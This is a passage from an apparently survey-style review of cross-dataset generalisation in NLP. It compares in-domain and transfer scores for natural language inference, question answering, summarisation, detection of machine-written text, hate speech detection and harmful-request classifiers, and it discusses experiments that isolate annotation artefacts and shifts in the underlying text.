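The newest broad set of scores comes from Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned three commercial language models on 10,000 SNLI examples each, less than 2% of the training set, and fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later model of the same general kind, on all of it. Each score is an average over five runs:

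| Model | SNLI | MultiNLI | WANLI | ANLI, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 85.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1 | 87.8 | 61.6 | 53.2 |
| Command R | 91.1 | 87.0 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 | 72.7 |

The source drop from SNLI to MultiNLI is between 4 and 7 points for every model here, compared with 14.9 for BERT and 30.4 for BiLSTM-max in the older experiment. Stacey and colleagues don't give scores for the same models trained on MultiNLI in this comparison. If the 89.9 that Negru and colleagues report for RoBERTa-large is a fair substitute for the missing score, that model's target drop is about 4 points.

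Stacey and colleagues conclude that large language models are substantially more robust than older models and should replace them as the standard for comparison. The evidence is strong on ANLI but weak on MultiNLI and WANLI, where DeBERTa-large performs about as well as the large language models. ANLI is also harder for the older models because workers wrote its examples to make models of that type fail. RoBERTa-large scored 29.4 and 28.3 on the second and third rounds, both below chance.

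The paper's more surprising result concerns the effect of the training itself. The team compared two of the commercial models before fine-tuning, when they had only a few examples in the prompt, with the same models afterwards. They averaged the scores over two groups of other datasets, a harder group that includes ANLI and WANLI and an easier one that includes MultiNLI:

| Model | SNLI | Harder datasets | Easier datasets |
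|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

Training on SNLI raised both models' scores on SNLI but lowered their scores on the harder datasets, by 5.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0 for Gemini. The team classed a dataset as harder if GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which could exaggerate that model's decline, but Gemini's scores weren't used in the selection and fell further. Gemini could evidently handle many of the harder examples before training, so its low score afterward doesn't mean it was never able to draw the inferences. Fine-tuning seems to have replaced a fairly general way of answering with one better suited to SNLI.

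Newer models have since replaced both, and many researchers who build new NLI systems still don't run the test. In October 2026, Feng and Bikakis trained separate versions of their system for SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK and said they had not tested transfer between datasets.

### Training on NLI and failing at NLI

In *SeqGPT*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many tasks in English and Chinese. To see which tasks help with which, they also trained a series of models on one task each, such as NLI, relation extraction or reading comprehension, and tested every model on datasets that none of them had trained on. For nearly every task, the model trained on that task did best, but on NLI the model trained on NLI did worst.

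Yu and colleagues suggest that NLI datasets differ in how they classify pairs of sentences, so the boundaries a model learns from some of them are wrong for others. If so, this is concept shift strong enough to make training on the same task worse than training on a different one. But the evidence is thin. The test used 48 examples from each split of each dataset, and the paper shows the single-task results only as shares of the best score in each column, so the size of the failure is unclear. The scoring measured overlap with the expected wording as well as exact matches, so a model might also lose points for using a label name from its training data, which would reflect a more superficial difference between datasets.

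### Whether the models or the datasets were at fault

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that the best models of the time had failed to capture the meaning of inference in a way that carried over to new data. They also concluded that each dataset covers only a fraction of what inference involves, so a model trained on one will fail on another that defines the task slightly differently.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, extends the first conclusion to large language models, which he thinks rely more on sophisticated pattern recognition than on reasoning. Besides the BERT scores, he cites a later experiment in which Talman and three co-authors fine-tuned BERT on sentences corrupted until they were meaningless. BERT still scored implausibly well on intact pairs, which suggests that it didn't need the sentences' meaning to predict the labels. These results are good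 evidence about BERT but weaker evidence about the models of 2026, and the drop from SNLI to MultiNLI has shrunk a great deal since BERT.

Lappin also describes a contrary result from Sadat and Caragea, who built an NLI dataset from scientific papers in five subject areas. RoBERTa lost only about 2 points when tested on an area it hadn't trained on. The vocabulary differed between areas, but one team had set the labelling rule for all of them. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) reports something similar for implied entailment, where the hypothesis follows from what the premise suggests without stating it. Its dataset, INLI, has four parts drawn from different sources. A model fine-tuned on three of them did better on the unseen fourth than GPT-4 and Claude 3 did with prompts containing examples from all four. Researchers sometimes design their tests to avoid the labelling problem. Boglioni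 and colleagues, for example, removed all the neutral examples from their NLI datasets because annotation policies differed.

The best way to choose between the two explanations is to see which drops have shrunk as models improved. Better models should close a gap caused by poor understanding, but not one caused by conflicting labels. From SNLI to MultiNLI, whose makers used nearly the same instructions, the cross-dataset score rose from 55.7 for BiLSTM-max to 75.5 for BERT and 88.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. From MultiNLI to SICK, it rose only from 54.1 for BiLSTM-max to 55.0 for BERT and 56.6 for RoBERTa-large, and GPT-4o reached only 60.4 with a prompt. Poor understanding therefore fits most of the old drop between SNLI and MultiNLI, and conflicting labels probably account for much of the remaining drop on SICK. Researchers could check this by relabelling a sample of SICK under SNLI's instructions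 and scoring a model trained on SNLI against the new labels.

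## The same experiment in question answering, summarisation and text detection

Researchers have also run cross-dataset tests on question answering, summarisation, and the detection of machine-written text and hate speech. These tasks differ in how much room they leave for conflicting labels like those that separate SICK from SNLI. There is less room in question answering, because a question about a passage usually has one right answer, and in detecting machine-written text, because who wrote a text is a matter of fact. There is more room in summarisation, because an article has many acceptable summaries, and in hate speech detection, because whether a post is hateful depends on the definition used.

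### Question answering: models trained on SQuAD

In extractive question answering, a model reads a question and a passage and marks the words in the passage that answer the question. Exact match is the share of questions on which the model marks exactly the reference answer. F1 here gives partial credit for overlapping words, so it is a different measure from the macro-F1 used for classification.

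For SQuAD, the best-known dataset, online workers wrote questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. By 2019, some researchers were claiming that models had passed human scores on it. Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, asked whether such models had learned to answer questions in general. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and tested it on four other datasets without further training. TriviaQA pairs questions by trivia enthusiasts with passages that its makers searched for afterwards. In QuAC, a "student" questions a "teacher" about a Wikipedia article. QA-SRL asks who did what in a single sentence, and QA-ZRE asks for particular kinds of fact, such as where a person studied. These are the F1 scores:

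| Tested on | BERT trained on SQuAD | BERT trained on all the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 72.5 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 88.2 |

Yogatama and colleagues concluded from the results in the first column that there is "a substantial gap between learning a task and learning a dataset". The second column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, in which they trained one BERT model on all five datasets as well as SNLI and MultiNLI. Its scores can substitute for the missing in-domain scores, though a model trained on one dataset alone might score higher.

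When trained on SQuAD, BERT scores 30.3 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD, and 31.2 points lower on QA-ZRE. Training on all the datasets raises its score on QA-ZRE by 32.9 points, but its score on QuAC by only 3.8. This suggests that BERT does badly on QuAC mostly because the dataset is hard, and on QA-ZRE because it lacked something it could have learned from other examples. The figure for TriviaQA is less precise, since its validation set had only 300 questions.

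Yogatama and colleagues also trained the SQuAD model further on TriviaQA. Its SQuAD score fell quickly, and no learning rate they tried produced good results on TriviaQA without lowering the SQuAD score. Training on a mix of both datasets from the start avoided the problem.

### Question answering: a full grid

Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, ran the experiment on ten question-answering datasets. They trained on 75,000 examples from each large dataset, so differences in training size don't affect the comparison. These are BERT's exact-match scores for five of them, with in-domain scores on the diagonal:

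| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 78.0 | 31.8 | 8.4 | 37.8 | 11.8 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | 46.0 | 10.1 | 37.6 | 8.0 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 60.7 | 8.8 |
| HotpotQA | 54.5 | 25.6 | 19.6 | 37.3 | 24.2 |

The average drop over the 20 cross-dataset cells is 25.2 points. The smallest target drop is 7.5 points, from SearchQA to TriviaQA. Both datasets consist of trivia questions and use web search snippets as passages.

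The choice between source drop and target drop matters again for SQuAD and NewsQA. The source drop is 46.2 points from SQuAD to NewsQA but −14.4 points in the other direction, because even a model trained on news articles scores higher on SQuAD. The target drops are 14.2 and 17.6 points, respectively.

Talmor and Berant attribute poor transfer to differences in the language of the passages, the language of the questions and the kind of reasoning required. They could test the first of these separately, because they had three versions of TriviaQA with the same questions but different passages: Google snippets, Bing snippets or Wikipedia pages. On Google snippets, a model trained on Google snippets scored 60.7, one trained on Bing snippets 57.2 and one trained on Wikipedia pages 48.4. The last figure means a target drop of 12.3 points from a change of passages alone. (Researchers who re-collected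 SQuAD's test questions by the original procedure have also tested the effect of new text.)

The questions can matter even more. Each WikiHop question is just the name of a thing and a relation, not a sentence, and no model trained on another single dataset scored above 12.6 on WikiHop. After further training on at most 15,000 of WikiHop's own examples, the score rose to 50.5. The original scores were therefore low mostly because the models did not recognise what was being asked.

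### What training on more datasets bought

Talmor and Berant also made a mixed training set of 75,000 examples, with 15,000 from each of five datasets. On five smaller datasets outside the mixture, training on it worked nearly as well as training on the best single source for each, averaging 3.7% lower. The best source varied by target dataset, and identifying it takes labelled examples from the target, so the mixture is safer when the target is unknown.

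Enlarging the mixture from 37,000 to 375,000 examples raised scores on the five unseen datasets by an average of 3.4 points. Talmor and Berant report a 26% average improvement, which makes the gain look larger than it was. Most of that percentage comes from DROP, a dataset of questions about quantities, where exact match rose from 6.3 to 11.3. A model trained on the largest mixture scored only 31.3 on ComQA, a set of questions from a community website, compared with 51.6 for a model trained on ComQA itself.

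A competition later that year tested the idea with more datasets. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, converted 18 datasets to a single format. Ten teams trained systems on six of them and submitted them for testing on the other twelve. The teams had some development examples from six of the test datasets and didn't know what the remaining six were. These are average F1 scores:

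| System | Six training datasets | Six partly known datasets | Six hidden datasets | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, the organisers' baseline | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| D-Net, the winner | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |

Both systems did better on the hidden datasets than on the partly known ones, so the hidden datasets were probably easier. D-Net beat the baseline by 10.7 points on the twelve test datasets and by 7.8 points on the training datasets, so the gap between training and test datasets shrank only from 14.5 points for the baseline to 11.6 for D-Net.

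The choice of pretrained model seems to have mattered most. The top three systems all used XLNet, a newer model than BERT. By contrast, one team trained its system so that a second network could not predict which dataset an example came from, and this added only 0.4 points to the BERT-Large baseline. A possible reason from theory is that making the inputs look alike doesn't help if the datasets need different answers.

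All the teams had the same six training datasets, so comparing their results doesn't show how much each additional dataset helped. But Apple's team found that models trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA did relatively poorly on other datasets, and that using fewer examples from these two raised the overall score.

Fisch and colleagues also fine-tuned the BERT-Large baseline separately on the development examples of each partly known dataset, which numbered between 674 and 2,948. This raised its average by 4.6 points, but D-Net still did better on five of the six datasets without that training. If D-Net's target drop were measured against these fine-tuned models, it would be negative on those five, which would reflect BERT more than transfer. The score of a model fine-tuned on so few target examples is therefore a poor substitute for a proper in-domain score.

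### Summarisation: two summary measures

Summarisation has no single right answer, so researchers usually compare a model's summary with a reference summary written by a person. The most common measure, ROUGE, counts the words or phrases that the two share. *CDEvalSumm* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses ROUGE to test 11 systems on five datasets: two of news articles (CNN/DailyMail and XSum) and one each of medical papers (PubMed), patents (BigPatent) and posts from the forum Reddit. Five of the systems are extractive, meaning they copy whole sentences from the document, and the other six are abstractive, meaning they write new sentences.

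Each system has a five-by-five table of scores, and Chen and colleagues condense it into two numbers. With s(i, j) as the score of a system trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j, and N as the number of datasets:

stiffness = (1/N²) Σ s(i, j)

stableness = (1/N²) Σ s(i, j) / s(j, j) × 100%

Stiffness is the average of all the scores in the table. Stableness is the average after dividing each score by the in-domain score for the same test. Each ratio equals 100% minus the target drop as a percentage of the target's in-domain score, so stableness is a relative form of the target drop.

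The paper illustrates the difference with two invented systems and two datasets. System A scores 48 and 45 in-domain and 40 and 41 across datasets. System B scores 61 and 69 in-domain and 43 and 46 across datasets. B has higher stiffness (55 against 44) because all its scores are higher, but A has higher stableness (94% against 84%) because its scores fall less when the training data changes.

Both measures include the diagonal of the table, where stableness is always 100%. With five datasets, the diagonal makes up a fifth of the values in the average, and removing it widens the differences. BART, the strongest abstractive system, has a stableness of 73.8%, but across datasets it keeps only 67% of the in-domain score on average.

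These are the results for five of the systems. The first column averages their in-domain scores, and all scores count single words in common (ROUGE-1):

| System | Type | In-domain average | Stiffness | Stableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Abstractive | 42.9 | 31.7 | 73.8% |
| BE2T | Abstractive | 37.4 | 23.5 | 62.9% |
| BERT-match | Extractive | 34.9 | 32.3 | 92.0% |
| T2T | Abstractive | 32.5 | 19.8 | 62.1% |
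| Trans-non | Extractive | 29.1 | 28.0 | 99.1% |

The rankings change a good deal. BE2T, which reads the document with BERT, ranks second of the 11 systems in-domain, but seventh on stiffness and tenth on stableness. Chen and colleagues found that every extractive system was more stable than every abstractive one, and they call most abstractive systems "extremely brittle".

High stableness isn't always good, though. A program that copied the first few sentences of every document would have a stableness of 100%, because its output wouldn't depend on the training data. Trans-non is close to such a program. Its in-domain scores are within about a point of the opening-sentences method's on both news datasets and on PubMed, and it loses almost nothing when the training data changes because it learned little from it.

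### House style and the right summary

The abstractive systems lose more partly because they learn how a dataset's summaries are written, and each dataset has its own style. CNN/DailyMail summaries copy long stretches of the article. An XSum summary is a single sentence, mostly in new words, that answers the question "What is the article about?" PubMed's summaries are the abstracts of papers, and Reddit's are the short versions that people add to their own posts. CNN/DailyMail and XSum both consist of news articles, so a model could handle articles from both equally well and still write the wrong kind of summary for one. This difference in style is concept shift, since the same document would have a different reference summary in another dataset.

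The effect on scores can be large. Chen and colleagues calculated that the best possible selection of sentences from the document would score 55.2 on CNN/DailyMail but only 30.4 on XSum. BART, which writes its own sentences, scored 44.7 on XSum after training on it. Some of the difference between extractive and abstractive systems on XSum therefore comes from what its editors wanted in a summary.

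A measure that doesn't use the reference summary can reverse the result. Chen and colleagues used an automatic checker to estimate what share of a summary's sentences agreed with the original document. For BART tested on XSum articles, the share was 24.7% after training on XSum and 77.9% after training on CNN/DailyMail. XSum's style requires a model to condense a whole article into one new sentence, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

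The checker is unreliable, however. One extractive system trained and tested on patents scored only 74.1%, although it copied every sentence from the document. The direction of the result for BART is plausible, but the checker may also give higher scores to copied wording, so the true gap could be smaller.

### Detecting machine-written text

People who use a detector of machine-written text can't choose which texts it will have to classify. These include texts on new subjects, from new prompts and from language models released after the detector was trained.

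*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, the 2026 study of the PAN CLEF and COLING datasets, tested four standard classifiers that use 30 measurable features of a text, such as the number of paragraphs. PAN CLEF consists of essays, news and fiction, while COLING ranges from encyclopaedia articles to peer reviews. When trained on PAN CLEF, the XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees, scored 96.94 F1 on that dataset but 67.23 on COLING. The classifiers trained on COLING scored almost as well on PAN CLEF as on COLING. The study suggests that COLING's variety may produce more robust detectors, or that COLING may be harder.

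The study's own table has all the scores needed to compare these explanations. Subtraction gives the following drops:

| Classifier | Source drop, PAN CLEF to COLING | Source drop, COLING to PAN CLEF | Target drop, PAN CLEF to COLING | Target drop, COLING to PAN CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 20.8 | −1.3 | 0.2 | 19.3 |
| XGBoost | 29.7 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 18.4 |
| Random forest | 21.0 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 15.9 |
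| Logistic regression | 19.0 | −7.3 | −1.0 | 12.6 |

When measured by target drop, the asymmetry reverses for all four classifiers. They lose more when trained on COLING and tested on PAN CLEF than the other way round. COLING's difficulty explains the original pattern, and the scores provide no evidence that training on COLING produces a more robust detector.

These results also don't show that PAN CLEF is better training data, because most of the scores outside PAN CLEF are hardly better than those from giving every text the same label. F1 here treats machine-written texts as the positive class, and these make up about 63% of the COLING test texts. A program that labelled every text as machine-written would score about 77 on COLING and about 78 on PAN CLEF. Of the four classifiers trained on COLING, two scored below this baseline on COLING itself, and the best scored 80.25. On PAN CLEF,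 the four scored between 78.1 and 82.8. They may seem to transfer well mainly because they tend to label texts as machine-written.

In the study's error analysis, the random forest trained on COLING labelled 2,753 of 3,720 human-written COLING texts (74%) as machine-written, which supports this reading. COLING's official measure, macro-F1, would have exposed the problem, because always answering "machine-written" would score only about 39.

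The team may also have prepared the features incorrectly. The most influential feature in the PAN CLEF model is part-of-speech diversity, which the study defines as the entropy of the tags that a program gives to the words. It averages about 2.2 on PAN CLEF and 12 on COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 tags, but taggers for English use a few dozen. The team probably calculated the feature differently for the two datasets, which could by itself lower the scores of detectors trained on PAN CLEF.

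A further test used text from GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all newer than both datasets. The best PAN CLEF detector missed 23.3% of the GPT-5.2 texts but less than 1% of the others. The best COLING detector missed 3.4% of the GPT-5.2 texts and 18.4% of the Gemini texts. Neither pattern would have been easy to predict from the other results. The test included no human writing, so it couldn't measure how often the detectors mislabel human text as machine-written.

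### New prompts, new generators and new datasets

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, from January 2026, varies one factor at a time. It uses human writing from four sources: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. For each text, seven language models wrote a counterpart on the same subject under each of six kinds of prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned two small pretrained models as detectors, training a separate detector for each combination of source, generator and prompt.

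Changing the prompt had the smallest effect. Most kinds of prompt made little difference, but accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when either the training or the test texts came from prompts that included three human-written examples. Changing the generator mattered more for some pairs of models. Detectors trained on text from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama, while transfer between most other generators was steadier.

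The largest drops came from changing the dataset. Detectors trained on abstracts had an accuracy as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give 50% because each human text had one machine counterpart. Detectors trained on reviews or answers did better on news. In-domain accuracy was nearly perfect on every dataset, so the in-domain difference is close to zero and the source and target drops are about equal, at roughly 40 points in the worst case. The difficulty of the target therefore can't explain these drops, though it could for PAN CLEF and COLING.

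The team tested whether 80 features of the text, such as verb tenses and pronouns, could explain the drop in accuracy. For each feature, they measured how much the difference between human and machine writing changed from training to test, and correlated this change with accuracy. Dozens of features had correlations that stayed significant after correction for multiple testing when the generator changed, but none did when the dataset changed. Among the features that the paper discusses, passive voice came closest, with a correlation of about 0.3. Weak effects were harder to confirm across datasets because there were fewer data points (112, against 196 for generators), but no single feature seems to explain most of the drop.

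### Hate speech and its definitions

Research on hate speech has reached a similar result, though there is less agreement about the labels. According to *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025), studies consistently find that a classifier trained on one dataset or platform does poorly on others. A model may rely on particular slurs or the names of minorities, and then miss hatred expressed in other words. Implicit hate speech is especially difficult because models tend to represent it much like harmless posts. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) argues that evaluations on academic datasets have led researchers to overestimate how well detectors work. It also criticises cross-dataset tests in this field for seldom measuring how the two datasets differ.

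Differing definitions are a second cause of poor transfer. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) calls hate speech a contested concept and notes that the datasets are based on different understandings of it. This makes models hard to compare and limits how well they apply to other data. *xList-Hate* (2026) attributes poor transfer to both the shortcuts that models learn from a dataset and differences in labelling criteria.

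A difference in definitions alone can greatly lower a detector's score, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 posts attack a group, 30 are offensive but not attacks, and 60 are neither. One dataset counts only the 10 attacks as hate speech, and another also counts the 30 offensive posts. A detector that has learned the first definition perfectly finds 10 of the 40 posts labelled as hate speech in the second dataset, with no false positives. Its precision is 100% and its recall 25%, for an F1 of 40. A detector that has learned the second definition perfectly also gets an F1 of 40 on the first dataset, with 25% precision and 100% recall.

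Real datasets differ in this way, including the four benchmarks on which *PersonaHate* (2026) tests detectors. Two distinguish hate speech from offensive language, a third uses the labels "hate", "offensive" and "normal", and the fourth rates posts by severity, so a yes-or-no label requires a cut-off. The detectors were trained on examples that language models wrote in the voices of various personas, and the best one scored above 70 F1 on three of the four benchmarks. Different labelling schemes evidently don't prevent all transfer, perhaps because the most extreme posts count as hateful under any of them. However, the target drop can't be calculated from these scores alone.

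*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), which covers 14 languages, lists possible reasons why training data in one language helps or fails to help in another, including label definitions, dataset size, language similarity and when the posts were collected. The collection date could also matter within a single language, since slurs and their targets change.

### Classifiers of harmful requests

Companies that run language models often use a classifier to screen requests before the model answers. Developers usually train the classifier on a collection of many datasets, but it also has to recognise harmful requests written after its training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether such classifiers work on a dataset outside the collection. The classifiers used a language model's internal activations to sort requests into malicious and benign.

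Fomin compared two ways of testing on a collection of 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In the stricter test, Fomin left out one whole dataset, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. Fomin measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious request higher than a random benign one. A Llama model's AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 in the stricter test. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. This gap is a kind of target drop. Both tests use the same test requests and differ only in the training data, so differences in difficulty can't explain it.

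Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could label their requests correctly by recognising the dataset. Another classifier identified a request's dataset 96.6% of the time. This shortcut doesn't fully explain the accuracy gap, because five datasets with both kinds of request had an average gap of 12.5 points. Several standard methods for making a classifier ignore differences between datasets failed to close the gap.

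### What the tasks share and where they differ

The same mistaken conclusion about asymmetry is available in every task for which researchers have a full table of scores. Reversing the direction changes the sign of the in-domain difference, so:

difference between source drops = difference between target drops + 2 × in-domain difference

Any difference in difficulty therefore counts twice. The source drops for SQuAD and NewsQA differ by 60.6 points, but their target drops differ by only 3.4 points. For XGBoost on PAN CLEF and COLING, the in-domain difference contributes 36.8 points to the asymmetry, which is more than the total asymmetry. If researchers compare only source drops, the harder dataset in both pairs looks like the better one to train on, as it does with SciFact and HealthVer.

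The tasks differ in what could reduce the target drop. In question answering, the reference answer is usually right whichever dataset the question came from, so one model can learn several datasets together, as the jointly trained BERT did. In summarisation and hate-speech detection, a model also needs to know which style or definition the user wants. It can't learn this from more training examples unless something in the input identifies the style or definition, but a written instruction might specify it.

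In the detection of machine-written text, the label records where the text came from, so annotators can't disagree about its definition, but scores can still drop by about 40 points on a new dataset. A person and a language model can write the same sentence, so a detector has to rely on statistical patterns in how each writes. Those patterns change with the subject and with each new model, so a rule that worked on the training data can fail elsewhere even if all the labels are correct.

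## Experiments that isolate why scores fall

Two datasets for the same task usually differ in several ways, so a low cross-dataset score has at least four possible causes. The model may have relied on annotation artefacts that the target dataset lacks, the target's text may be unfamiliar to the model, its labellers may have followed a different rule, or its examples may be harder for any model or more often mislabelled. Some experiments change one of these causes and hold the rest roughly fixed, while other experiments remove one and measure whether the score recovers.

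### Predicting the label without the premise

The simplest check for artefacts in NLI is to hide the premise. A label describes how two sentences are related, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. Three teams ran this hypothesis-only test at about the same time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, against 34.3% for the most common label. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3% from a still simpler method that treats each word separately. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a neural network on ten datasets:

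| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them for a given label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates about who did what | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | One word swapped for a supposed paraphrase | 61.1 | 57.5 |
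| SICK | Rules applied to captions | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Add-one RTE | An adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| MPE | Simplified captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| DPR | A pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, with by far the largest gain on SNLI. Not all of these gains come from artefacts, because a classifier can do well on SPR with some knowledge of the world. A typical SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", which is likely to be true of any judge.

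In SNLI the clues look more like the writers' habits. Gururangan and colleagues found that "sleeping" points to contradiction, since it rules out nearly any activity in a photograph, and so does "cat", because so many of the photographs show dogs. Neutral hypotheses tend to be long, often because the writer added a purpose, while entailed ones tend to be short and general. Some of this may come from the instructions, whose example of an entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most strongly associated with entailment.

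A high hypothesis-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but a model that sees both sentences might not use it. Tsuchiya tested this by training two neural networks on SNLI with the premises intact, then replacing every word of the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word. One network's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 54.1% and the other's from 81.4% to 48.6%. Both scores remained well above chance, so both networks had learned to predict labels from the hypothesis alone.

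A low hypothesis-only score is weaker evidence that a dataset is clean. Vania and colleagues got lower scores from their automatically paired sentences, but warned that the data might just be of lower quality, since noisy labels are hard to predict from any input.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers can also predict labels from the hypothesis alone in NLI datasets written by language models. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on one such dataset did much better on the others than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models write hypotheses with similar patterns.

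### Artefacts that carry over

Artefacts that don't carry over to another dataset widen the gap between in-domain and cross-dataset scores, but some do carry over. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested hypothesis-only models across datasets in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They measured AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 0.85 on SNLI, about 0.63 on both MultiNLI and SICK, and 0.51 on JOCI. A model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46 on JOCI, so the clues it had learned were slightly misleading there.

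The SICK result can be consistent with the table above, where hiding the premise left no advantage on SICK, because the two use different measures. More than half of SICK's pairs are neutral, and Tsuchiya's classifier answered "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs. A weak clue can raise AUC by leading a classifier to give "contradiction" a slightly higher probability for real contradictions than for other pairs, even if "contradiction" is never the most probable answer.

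Artefacts can therefore raise a cross-dataset score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the pair of datasets. When a model is trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, or the reverse, part of a good score comes from habits that the writers of the two datasets shared.

### An encoder without any knowledge of language

Hiding the premise works only for tasks with two inputs. Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh (2022), in *Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models*, used a more general control. Their task was to decide whether a marked word is metaphorical, as "won" is in "We won the argument". They froze BERT's weights and trained a small classifier on its vectors for each word. They repeated the experiment with a BERT whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing from pretraining. All four datasets had equal numbers of metaphorical and literal examples, and all the training sets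 were the same size.

With random weights, accuracy was between 54.9% and 65.0% when training and test examples came from the same dataset, and between 49.5% and 56.0% when they came from different ones. The 56.0% comes from two datasets that share a corpus. Without that pair, the cross-dataset average was 50.9%, almost exactly chance.

A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so the classifier can learn which words in its training set were usually metaphorical. This lets it beat chance on new examples from the same dataset but is almost useless on other datasets. The effect was largest on TroFi, which covers only 51 verbs. The classifier scored 65.0% there with random weights and 68.7% with pretrained weights. An in-domain score on TroFi is therefore a very poor measure of how much information about metaphor BERT contains. When trained on one dataset and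 tested on another, the classifier with pretrained weights scored between 54.6% and 72.6% and beat the random version on every pair, so some of the information it used carried over.

Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that the random version exploited annotation biases. Some of what it learned may have been true, though, because certain verbs are used metaphorically more often than others. It may also have failed elsewhere only because the other datasets contain different words. The control measures how much of a score a model can get without knowledge of language, but it doesn't separate the effect of artefacts from that of unfamiliar vocabulary.

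### New text collected by the old procedure

To isolate the effect of text, researchers need datasets built by the same procedure from different sources. MultiNLI's genres meet that condition, and Calderon and colleagues found that fine-tuned RoBERTa-large loses only about 1.5 points on average between them. An experiment in question answering was much less reassuring.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the making of SQuAD on four new bodies of text. They used the original instructions and worker interface, adjusted the original pay for inflation, and chose passages of similar length. They then ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the new questions. For comparison, the graduate students and postdocs on the team answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 SQuAD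 examples. These are the falls in F1 from the original SQuAD score:

| New test set | Models, on average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The Wikipedia row shows that scores barely fall when the procedure is repeated on the same kind of text, so the models had not merely adapted to SQuAD's much-used test questions. Almost all of the fall on Reddit and Amazon therefore comes from the change of text, including the different questions that workers asked about it. People's scores fell about as much on new Wikipedia articles as on Amazon reviews, so the reviews weren't much harder for them, and ambiguous questions or wrong answers can't explain the models' 17-point fall.

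Miller and colleagues built only test sets, so they couldn't measure a target drop, and the human baseline doesn't replace one. They tried to explain the falls in score by answer type, sentence structure and the kind of reasoning required, but none of the three accounted for more than a small part. Delphi, a system trained on SQuAD and five other datasets, did better on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained on SQuAD alone, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused some of the difficulty.

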